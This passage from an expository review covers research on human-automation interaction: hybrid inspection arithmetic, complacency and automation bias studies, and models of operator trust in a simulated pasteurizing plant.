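Some evidence already supported hybrid systems. See and colleagues recount that Drury and Sinclair tested an automated system on roller bearings in 1983 and found that neither unaided people nor full automation was effective. Ten years later, Hou, Lin and Drury found that combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any one alone. Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998), in *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, found that a hybrid method took substantially less time than manual inspection and caused fewer errors, though they cautioned that a company must also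 consider the cost.

Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of best system performance*, compared three arrangements:

- a person who searched and decided alone;
- a computer that searched and a person who decided;
- a person and a computer who shared both search and decision.

The shared arrangement performed best, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that inspection should use both people and computers. But none of the three arrangements was fully automated, so the comparison is better evidence against using a person alone than against using a machine alone.

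Drury's model may explain why sharing helped. Suppose that a person's search finds 70% of defects, a computer's finds 85%, and the person rejects 90% of the defects that either finds. The person alone catches 63%. If the computer does all the searching, the total rises to about 77%, but the person has no chance to correct the computer's misses. If both search, and their misses are unrelated, they find 95.5% of defects between them and the person rejects about 86% of all defects. This takes longer, because the person has to search the whole board again.

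Jiang and colleagues also varied the computer's criterion for marking a defect. A "conservative" machine has a strict criterion and a "risky" one has a lax criterion. The names can mislead, because the risky machine misses fewer defects. It was best on measures of accuracy. This makes sense if a person checks the results, because people can dismiss a false mark faster than they can find a missed defect.

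It is less clear that a factory should use this setting, because Sorkin and Woods's result favours machines with few false alarms. Both results may be right under different conditions. An inspector can check every mark carefully in a short experiment, but may start to ignore marks over a long shift if many are false alarms (the cry-wolf effect).

### Trust in conservative and risky machines

People's trust in a machine they work with may depend on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many. In *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system*, Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues (2004) used signal detection terms to classify the machine's errors as false alarms or misses, and had people rate their trust in it. They measured overall trust and four dimensions of trust: competence, predictability, reliability and faith, which roughly means confidence that the machine will cope in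 situations the person has not yet seen. They found that trust was sensitive to the type of error.

Master, Jiang and colleagues (2005), in *Measurement of trust over time in hybrid inspection systems*, tracked these ratings over three blocks of trials. Overall trust changed significantly with the conservative and risky machines, but not with a neutral one. Faith helped to predict overall trust in all three blocks for both biased machines. Predictability became important for the conservative machine only from the second block, perhaps because it takes a while to notice a pattern of misses. Competence mattered most for the risky machine and reliability for the neutral one.

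Both papers seem optimistic in suggesting that designers could use trust ratings to predict how people will divide the work with the machine. If the best predictor of trust changes with the machine's criterion and with experience, a designer would have to measure trust again after every adjustment. People also don't always act on the trust they report. *Theoretical issues in the design of visual inspection systems* (2004), a review from the same research programme, treated both the supervisor's perception of the machine and the division of functions in real time as unsolved problems.

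### The arithmetic of two inspectors

A simpler way is to have a person and a machine inspect every board separately, then combine their decisions using a rule. Suppose the person has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the machine has 90% and 10%. If their errors are independent, we can multiply the probabilities.

If the factory rejects a board when either inspector rejects it, a defect gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases, so the hit rate is 98%. A good board passes only when both accept it, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, so the false alarm rate is 14.5%. If the factory rejects a board only when both inspectors reject it, the hit rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The expected results for 10,000 boards, of which 100 are defective, are as follows.

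| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Defective boards rejected, of 100 | Good boards rejected, of 9,900 | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Machine alone | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Reject if either rejects | 98% | 14.5% | 98 | 1,436 | 6% |
| Reject only if both reject | 72% | 0.5% | 72 | 50 | 59% |

Rejecting a board when either the person or the machine rejects it catches 26 more defective boards than requiring both to reject it, but also throws out 1,386 more good ones. It is the better rule if missing a defective board is more than about 53 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

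The "either" and "both" rules are about equally good at telling defective boards from good ones. The person's d' is 2.49 and the machine's is 2.56. Combining them raises d' to 3.11 with the "either" rule and 3.16 with the "both" rule, so the choice of rule mainly sets the criterion. Optimally weighting graded confidence ratings from both inspectors would raise d' to 3.57, because a bare "accept" or "reject" discards information about how close the judgement was.

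This helps to explain a result in *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986), which used an optimization program to find the best payoffs for each member of a pair of inspectors. Two inspectors did better than one, as expected, but the rule for combining their decisions changed the system's performance by only 5–10%. The rule makes a large difference in the table because both inspectors keep the same criterion whichever rule the factory applies. Most of that difference disappears if the factory can adjust each inspector's criterion to suit the rule.

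If the machine searches and the person decides, the factory is in effect using a "both" rule, since it rejects a board only if the machine marks it and the person agrees. The person has far fewer boards to inspect, just 1,080, but the hit rate can't exceed the machine's 90%.

### Why independence fails

All these figures depend on the person and the machine making unrelated errors. Some defects, such as a hairline crack in a shadow, are hard for both to detect, so a person is more likely than usual to miss a defect that the machine has missed. This lowers the hit rate of the "either" rule below 98%.

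The order of inspection also matters. *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection gets worse with each successive reinspection. If the person reinspects the 8,920 boards that the machine has passed, only ten are defective, so prevalence has dropped from 1% to about 0.11%. The independent calculation assumes that the person still catches eight of the ten. But an inspector who finds almost nothing has good reason to search more briefly and adopt a stricter criterion for rejecting a board, and might catch only five. A third inspector would have even fewer defects to find. Spot checks would catch fewer still. If the supervisor checked 2% of the passed boards, even a perfect inspector would find nothing about four times out of five, because the sample would contain no defective board.

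Showing the person the machine's answer creates a more direct dependence. Suppose the person copies that answer half the time and inspects normally the other half. With the "both" rule, the hit rate rises from 72% to 81%, but the false alarm rate rises from 0.5% to about 5.3% and the PPV falls from 59% to about 13%. With the "either" rule, the hit rate falls from 98% to 94%. If the person always copies the machine, the second inspection adds nothing, and the two rules perform exactly as the machine would alone.

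Recent experiments outside manufacturing show how easily this happens. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's leading answers made them much more accurate on the items it had got right, but gave no meaningful improvement on the 76 it had got wrong, where correction was most needed. On those items people adopted wrong answers more often than not, though they might have got many of them wrong anyway. Giving people smaller subtasks without showing them the model's answers did not produce the same imbalance.

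Telling inspectors more about the machine's answer does not necessarily help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters tended to over-rely on a model's judgement when they saw it with the model's confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two outputs with opposing judgements seemed to reduce this over-reliance. A factory could also ask inspectors to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This keeps their decision independent but takes up the time that automation was supposed to save.

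### Inspection with machine learning

Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2003 that people still outperformed machines in most "attribute" inspection, the search for discrete blemishes or defects. This is now less true of repetitive work under controlled conditions. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robotic cell on Silverline's working kitchen-hood assembly line. Without manual intervention, the cell detects defects on the glass surface with about 85% accuracy and runs electrical and motor tests. The time to check each hood fell from 82 seconds to 61.

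An accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence. But most of the errors were false positives on white hoods, so the machine is closer to the risky kind that Jiang and colleagues found to work best with a person.

The usual division, in which the machine searches and the person decides, has also become less technically necessary. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) presents a system that classifies surface defects, highlights the parts of the image that influenced the classification, and uses fixed rules to turn its confidence and the defect's severity into a recommendation for quality control. The operator's part could shrink to approving the recommendation. The display also shows a judgement alongside its confidence and supporting evidence, much like the combinations that led raters to over-rely in the 2025 experiments. It is not yet known whether factory operators would respond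 the same way.

People kept their advantage for longer in inspections that need more knowledge of context. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared generative AI systems with human inspectors at finding usability problems in software. The humans found more problems and raised fewer false alarms, but they took longer and varied more. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence of how they compare now.

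The conclusion that a person and a computer together do better than a person alone now looks too general. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements for "smells", signs of a badly written requirement. With ChatGPT's help, they detected smells less accurately and saved no significant time. Their accuracy in classifying the smells did not change significantly. Drury's distinction between search and decision is still useful here, because a single overall score would have hidden that accuracy fell only in detection. The novices who started with ChatGPT also learned less from the exercise, which is a quicker version of the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

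At Silverline, eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection once the cell was in use. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* treats this as a reduction in visual workload, which it surely is, but it is also a large reduction in monitoring. Judging whether the operators looked too little would require knowing how many of the machine's errors they still caught.

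## Flight-simulator experiments: missed failures of reliable automation

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the consequences of its failures warrant. An operator who looks less often at a machine that usually works is not necessarily complacent, and may be using their time well. Aviation investigators used the term before anyone had measured complacency. By 1976, NASA's reporting scheme for air safety incidents had a code for it, defined as self-satisfaction that might lead to a lack of vigilance. That definition combines a state of mind with a behaviour, and an investigator who knows only that a pilot missed something has little evidence of either. From the late 1980s, experimenters tried to measure the behaviour using simplified flight and air traffic tasks on a computer screen.

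### Three tasks and an automated engine monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three tasks at once in four half-hour sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised software that monitored the engines. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what seems to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, which involved 24 adults.

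The engine display had four gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer moved off centre. Usually the software detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. After that the fault corrected itself.

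The software's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of this group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the second group to do better because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people who keep meeting a thing in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it.

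The two groups performed about equally at first, but then their performance differed. Over the whole experiment, people detected about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. Parasuraman and colleagues switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

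Half of the constant-reliability group had software that missed seven of the 16 faults in every block, and they did not do significantly better than the half whose software missed two. This rules out the simplest explanation, that people stay alert if they have more failures to respond to.

This had a large effect on how many faults the person and software caught together. Both groups' software caught 72% of faults on average. If the detection rates applied evenly, people would have raised the total to about 95% with the variable software but only 81% with the constant software. The better constant software would have reached about 92% with its human backup. These results don't justify making software erratic, since software that caught 99% of faults would outperform all of these combinations by itself.

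In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. People then detected nearly all of the failures, whether or not the software's reliability varied, as one would expect if the problem lay in how they divided their attention. With no joystick or fuel pumps to attend to, they could keep watching the gauges, and a fault that lasted ten seconds was hard to miss. The result also shows that the faults were easy enough to see and that people had not simply decided to trust the software and stop watching.

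Two details of the 1992 report cast some doubt on the word "complacency". First, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the software would handle the gauges, although they also told them to supervise it, so some of the neglect was obedience to instructions. Second, the constant group did no better than the variable group at the joystick or fuel task, so if they had moved their attention there from the gauges, it is unclear what they gained. The measures may have been too crude to show a benefit, or some of the attention may have gone to daydreaming.

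### Rare failures

Real automation fails far less often than two to seven times in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested monitoring with a single failure in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do, and fewer noticed it when it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The second finding resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's clock test, but each person had only one failure to detect, so the experiment can't show how any individual's monitoring changed.

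An earlier study for the FAA had found no loss of detection. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students had a computer that announced these pairs, but it missed two of the 24, one early in the session and one near the end.

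The aid missed two conflicts for each of the 20 students who used it, and they found 35 of those 40 (87.5%). The students without it found 36 of the same 40 (90%). Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the aid would make people worse, and increasingly so over the two hours, but reported that neither happened.

This result offers limited reassurance because, with so few observations, a true loss of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Students with the aid also took longer to find the first conflict it missed, averaging 28 seconds compared with 14 for those without it. The gap had nearly closed by the end, mostly because the students without the aid had slowed down.

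Each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so finding one after 28 seconds still counted as a success. The same delay would have counted as a miss in the engine task, where a fault lasted ten seconds. The radar students also had no competing joystick task, and Thackray and Touchstone had told them that backing up the computer was an important part of their job. The two studies are therefore compatible. A person who checks the machine less often will still find its errors if they last long enough, as a cracked weld in a photograph does but many problems in flight do not.

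### How often should an operator look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that these experiments did not prove complacency, because a missed failure shows only that the person did not detect it. To call the person complacent, an experimenter must show that the person looked less often than an optimal observer with the same tasks would have. They objected that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

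Suppose an operator can recognise a fault on the engine gauges at a glance, and each fault lasts 10 seconds. An operator who looks every 10 seconds will catch every fault. Looking every 20 seconds will catch half of them, and looking every 30 seconds will catch a third, which is about the share the constant group caught.

Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on what the glances cost. Let *V* be the value of catching a fault, *c* the cost of a glance (in joystick errors, say), *n* the number of faults that the software misses in ten minutes, and *T* the number of seconds between glances. If *T* is ten or more, the net benefit over ten minutes is:

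(10/T)nV − (600/T)c

This is positive when V/c is greater than 60/*n*. With the better software, *n* is 2, so the operator should look only if catching a fault is worth more than 30 glances. With the worse software, *n* is 7 and the threshold is about nine glances. If the value is between these thresholds, at 20 glances for example, the operator should watch the worse software and ignore the better one completely. That operator would miss every failure of the better software without being complacent.

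Intermediate schedules are never best in this example, because halving the number of glances also halves the number of faults caught. If faults matter enough, the operator should look every ten seconds whether the software misses two or seven. Bagheri and Jamieson reached a similar result with a fuller model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), where the optimal strategy was the same at every level of reliability. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this improvement was inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to a machine that works.

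An operator who looks often enough on average will still miss some faults if the glances come at random moments. With an average of one glance every ten seconds, the chance of catching a fault that lasts ten seconds is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, by the formula Drury used for random search. An investigator who saw only the 37% of faults that were missed might conclude that the operator had stopped paying attention.

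Researchers responded with eye-tracking data. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers using an automated conflict-detection aid. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar less than they did when working without the aid, while those who found it had not. This is good evidence that the aid led some controllers to look at the radar less, and that this contributed to their misses. It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because it compares how much controllers looked with and without the aid, and an operator with a good aid should look less than one without.

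A different kind of task comes closer to supplying the missing standard. Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnoses faults. Operators must click on a tank level or flow reading to see it, and it stays visible for ten seconds. Verifying most diagnoses requires two to four particular readings, so the experimenters know which readings a careful operator would check and which ones each person did check. This standard still doesn't account for the time and effort of checking, but someone who opens only one of four required readings before accepting a diagnosis has plainly not verified it.

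### Omission and commission errors

Complacency is one part of a larger set of problems. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms for how people deal with automation:

- *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or to biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, often because its alarms are so frequently false.
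- *Abuse* is the automation of functions by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever is left over.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term automation bias for the biased decisions that fall under *misuse*. People with this bias use the machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence themselves. This can cause an omission error, an error of reliance in which the person fails to respond because the machine raised no alarm. It can also cause a commission error, an error of compliance in which the person follows the machine's wrong advice.

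Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes how 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

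Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On the six events with wrong instructions, students followed the instruction an average of 3.92 times (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it gave correct notice 81% of the time when the actual figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain what they did. Those who believed that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

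The aid still improved the total score, from 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. It is possible to work out where the gain came from:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct when the aid was silent or wrong (12 events) | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Total | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses and prevented about six. If accuracy in each row stayed the same, the aid would help only if it was right on more than about 80% of events. That threshold is rough because the 12 special events seem to have been unusually easy. Students without the aid scored much higher on them than on the other 88, and automation bias does less harm on hard events that people would miss anyway. The totals also count all errors equally, although missing a fire is worse than pressing a button late.

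Mosier and colleagues found similar errors among professional airline pilots in a 1998 study, which suggests that the result was not just due to carelessness among students earning course credit. When an automated message falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed it was normal. Many later remembered seeing a further sign of fire that was not there.

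### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that complacency and automation bias are largely the same thing. In their model, a person's readiness to rely on automation depends on personality, attitudes and experience. This readiness, together with the automation's reliability and consistency and the person's workload, leads the person to pay less attention to the raw information, such as the gauges, and so lose some awareness of the situation. If the automation is working, nothing bad happens, which makes the person readier to rely on it next time. If it fails, the person may miss the failure or follow the wrong advice. Noticing such an error makes the person less ready to rely on it.

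The strongest support comes from the life-support simulator. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked all the readings they needed. Commission errors in this task therefore came mostly from not looking, as they do in engine monitoring.

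In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, people made commission errors in three ways. Some checked too little. Others saw that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. The rest had the contradictory readings open but did not seem to take them in. The second group had full information and judged it badly, which a theory of attention doesn't explain well unless "attention" is defined very broadly. Eye-tracking would have trouble detecting the third group's error, because they would have been looking in the right place.

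How much the type of aid matters is also uncertain. In Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) study of aircraft icing, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, complacency and automation bias were about the same whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out once the operator approved. Only the most automated aid left operators worse at taking over when it failed.

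### Training, instructions and a second crew member

In another experiment in her NASA report, Skitka tested several obvious remedies for missed failures, and they did little. The participants were 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and she taught a third group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

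Neither the order to verify nor the prompt made a significant difference. Learning about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but did not reduce omissions. This makes sense because a wrong instruction arrives at a definite moment and can remind a trained person to check, while nothing marks the moment when the aid fails to give one.

A second crew member did not help with either kind of error. On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people checked independently and each accepted wrong instructions at that rate, both would accept only 29%, or fewer than two of the six, so the pairs evidently did not check independently. Each may have left the checking to the other, as people in groups often do. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which simulated their other duties and gave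 them a reason to look away.

Training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, but they can reduce it. Even Skitka's short briefing cut commission errors by about a third. Experience of failure seems to work better than warnings. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more carefully than those who had not. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure affected users more strongly than a run of good performance did. However, planted failures may damage trust, as Bainbridge warned.

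Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift also has some support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave participants back the engine-monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants detected more automation failures afterwards. In the other experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of automation with ten minutes of manual control and found no lasting harm to performance when people took a task back.

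### When the aid is better than the person

Missed failures become less of a problem as automation improves, because there are fewer to miss, but people can then make results worse by overruling a machine that is usually right. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven mathematical models of how two sources of information might combine. People's sensitivity was far below the best possible and closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models.

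Signal detection theory can explain how this happens. Suppose the two colours are equally common and a person has a d' of 1, which makes them right 69% of the time alone. An aid that is right 93% of the time gives odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of its answer. The person should therefore shift their criterion by ln(13.3)/d', or 2.6 standard deviations, to favour that answer. They would then almost always agree with the aid, and the pair would be right 93% of the time, hardly better than the aid alone.

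If the person shifts the criterion only half as far, accuracy falls to 91%. If they shift it by half a standard deviation, accuracy falls to 82%. They then correct half of the aid's errors, but the aid makes so few that most of the answers they overrule are correct. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2023) found that people's choices fitted a mixture of two strategies, so one person can rely on the aid too much and too little within a few minutes. On some trials they copied the aid, and on others they adjusted their criterion in the right direction but by too little.

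This result is common outside experiments with dots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human checking may still be useful, because most experiments count every error equally, while a supervisor's main purpose may be to stop the few that would be disastrous.

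*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals an organisation might have for a human overseer. The least demanding is taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Detecting the AI's errors is harder, and the hardest is for the human and AI together to perform better than either could alone. The person in the dot example who catches half of the aid's errors does well on the second goal and badly on the third. An employer who hires someone to catch errors therefore also needs to count how many correct answers that person overturns.

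## The simulated pasteurizing plant: how operators' trust rises and falls

A person may overturn a machine's correct answers because they trust it too little, or miss its errors because they trust it too much. Around 1990, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurizing plant to study how trust changes with experience. Operators could switch the automation off at any time, so the experimenters could compare what operators said about the machine with whether they used it.

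### Running the plant

In the simulated plant, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation to repeat Muir and Moray's work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In Lee's version, milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty, which would shut down the plant.

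Operators set the heater by hand but can choose how to run the pump. In manual mode they type in a flow rate, and in automatic mode the computer matches the pump to the incoming milk. The experimenters could make the pump deliver 10% more than requested, or vary randomly around the request, and they could make its display wrong in the same two ways. After each run, operators rated their trust in the pump by marking a line that ran from "none at all" to "extremely high".

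*Trust in automation Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) likewise found that operators monitored untrusted controllers more often. People who trust automation may therefore miss the occasional faults that should lower their trust.

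Predictable faults reduced trust less than unpredictable ones, even when the predictable faults were larger. An operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for about 9% less, but can't do this for a pump that varies at random. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

### How trust falls and returns

Lee and Moray (1992) had operators rate their trust repeatedly while faults came and went, then fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is:

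trust(t) = 0.57 trust(t−1) − 0.74 fault(t) + 0.296 fault(t−1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t−1)

Each step from t−1 to t lasts six minutes. Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

A 35% fault therefore lowers trust by almost three points immediately, even if the operator keeps performance steady. If the fault lasts only one step, about five-sixths of the loss is recovered in the next step, and the remainder shrinks by 43% every six minutes. If the fault lasts longer, trust keeps falling, but by less each step. The first term causes this inertia by carrying more than half of each trust rating over to the next.

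The equation does not capture two things that Lee and Moray observed. When a fault was permanent, trust fell at first but began to recover once operators had learned to work around it. The equation gives new and familiar faults of the same size equal weight, so it can reflect this learning only if performance improves. Trust also did not fully recover after a fault was repaired, although in the equation it always does eventually.

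*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, suggests that trust recovered incompletely because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how the automatic pump would have behaved, and so didn't find out that it worked again. Jieun Lee describes a contrasting result from automated driving, where trust dipped just after the car signalled the driver to take over but otherwise kept rising as drivers experienced error-free automation. Their trust may have recovered because they went on to see the automation working.

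### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automatic pump may still use it if they think they would do worse by hand. Lee and Moray (1994) therefore also had operators rate their confidence in their own manual control. In their second equation, the share of time an operator uses the automation depends on trust minus self-confidence, on how much the operator used it in the previous step, and on a personal bias for or against automation.

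Suppose two operators run the pump through the same 35% fault, which lasts 18 minutes before someone repairs it. Both keep performance at 80, so the first equation gives them identical trust. One rates their self-confidence at 5 out of 10 and the other at 7. Suppose also that the percentage of time in automatic mode is half its previous value, plus five times the difference (trust minus self-confidence), plus 25. This equation has the same form as Lee and Moray's, but the weights are invented.

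| | Trust | Automatic use, self-confidence 5 | Automatic use, self-confidence 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 91% | 71% |
| Fault, first step | 6.2 | 76% | 56% |
| Fault, second step | 5.6 | 66% | 46% |
| Fault, third step | 5.4 | 60% | 40% |
| After repair, first step | 8.2 | 71% | 51% |
| After repair, second step | 8.6 | 78% | 58% |
| After repair, third step | 8.8 | 83% | 63% |

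During the fault, the more confident operator's trust falls below their self-confidence, and they come to run the pump mostly by hand. The other operator trusts the pump just as little but still mostly leaves it on automatic. Use of automatic control also lags behind trust. By the last row, trust has regained about nine-tenths of what it lost, while use has regained only about three-quarters.

Real operators were often less moderate than this and settled on either fully automatic or fully manual control. A small initial difference in trust can lead two operators to opposite extremes, because one switches the automation on and sees it work while the other never tries it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, later modelled the choice as a series of decisions in which the preference for one mode changes over time.

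John Lee reports that the model of trust, self-confidence and bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a good fit, but trust may explain only part of it. The model also includes past use and a personal bias. Since people who ran a pump automatically six minutes ago will probably still be doing so, the model would fit fairly well even if trust added little.

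Evidence from outside the plant also supports a role for self-confidence. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another experiment, an automated system was based on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

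### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See argue that trust can rest on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the automation does, such as whether the pump has delivered the requested flow. *Process* is how it works, such as the rule by which it matches the flow to the incoming milk, and whether that rule suits the situation. *Purpose* is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for what they intended. Trust that rests on only one kind tends to be fragile. For example, an operator who knows only that the pump has worked so far has little basis for judging whether to trust it when conditions change.

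Muir had expected operators' trust to develop in a fixed order, as she thought it did between people. Operators would first learn to predict the machine, then come to depend on it, and finally have faith in it. In her experiments with Moray, the order was reversed, and faith best predicted trust early on. Lee and See explain this by arguing that the order depends on what people learn first, since a new operator has a written description of what the machine is for but no experience of what it does.

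Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) did not replicate the reversed order in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. They found that dependability was the best predictor, and by Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, it was the best at every point measured, from the first use of the automatic pump to the final sessions. But the analysis covered only nine operators, all male students, and their ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so much at two of the points that the regression could hardly separate them. The result is therefore a stronger reason to abandon the idea of a fixed order than to adopt a new one.

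Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse, as Parasuraman and Riley use those terms. Lee and See add two requirements, *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution means that trust should change appreciably when the machine's ability does. An operator who gives nearly the same trust rating to a pump that works 95% of the time and one that works 60% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust should attach to particular functions and moments. A pump may deserve trust in normal running but not while the main vat is nearly empty.

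Calibration is hard to measure because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean that the operator expects the pump to work 70% of the time. It is easier to test whether trust rises and falls with the machine's ability than whether the level of trust is right. There is also no general level of reliability below which people stop trusting a machine. Lee and See cite estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for the point at which trust drops sharply. The order of events also matters, because people who first use a machine when it is unreliable continue to trust it less after it improves.

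### Acting on alarms and on silence

The pump performs a task, but many machines only signal whether something is wrong. For such machines, the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on silence. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) measured both. Compliance was the percentage of the aid's alarms after which the person rejected the bag, and reliance was the percentage of its "no target" messages after which the person passed it. Trust is an attitude that may influence both behaviours, and a person can score high on compliance and low on reliance, or the reverse.

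False alarms mainly reduce compliance because they make alarms less likely to be correct but hardly change how often silence is correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items contain a target, and that a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Its alarms are correct 67% of the time, and its silence is wrong 1.2% of the time. If the false alarm rate triples to 15%, only 40% of alarms are correct, but silence is still wrong only 1.3% of the time. If the misses triple instead, from 10 to 30, silence is wrong 3.4% of the time, but 61% of alarms are still correct. A person who tracks these rates should become less willing to act on alarms when false alarms triple, and less willing to stay idle during silence when misses triple.

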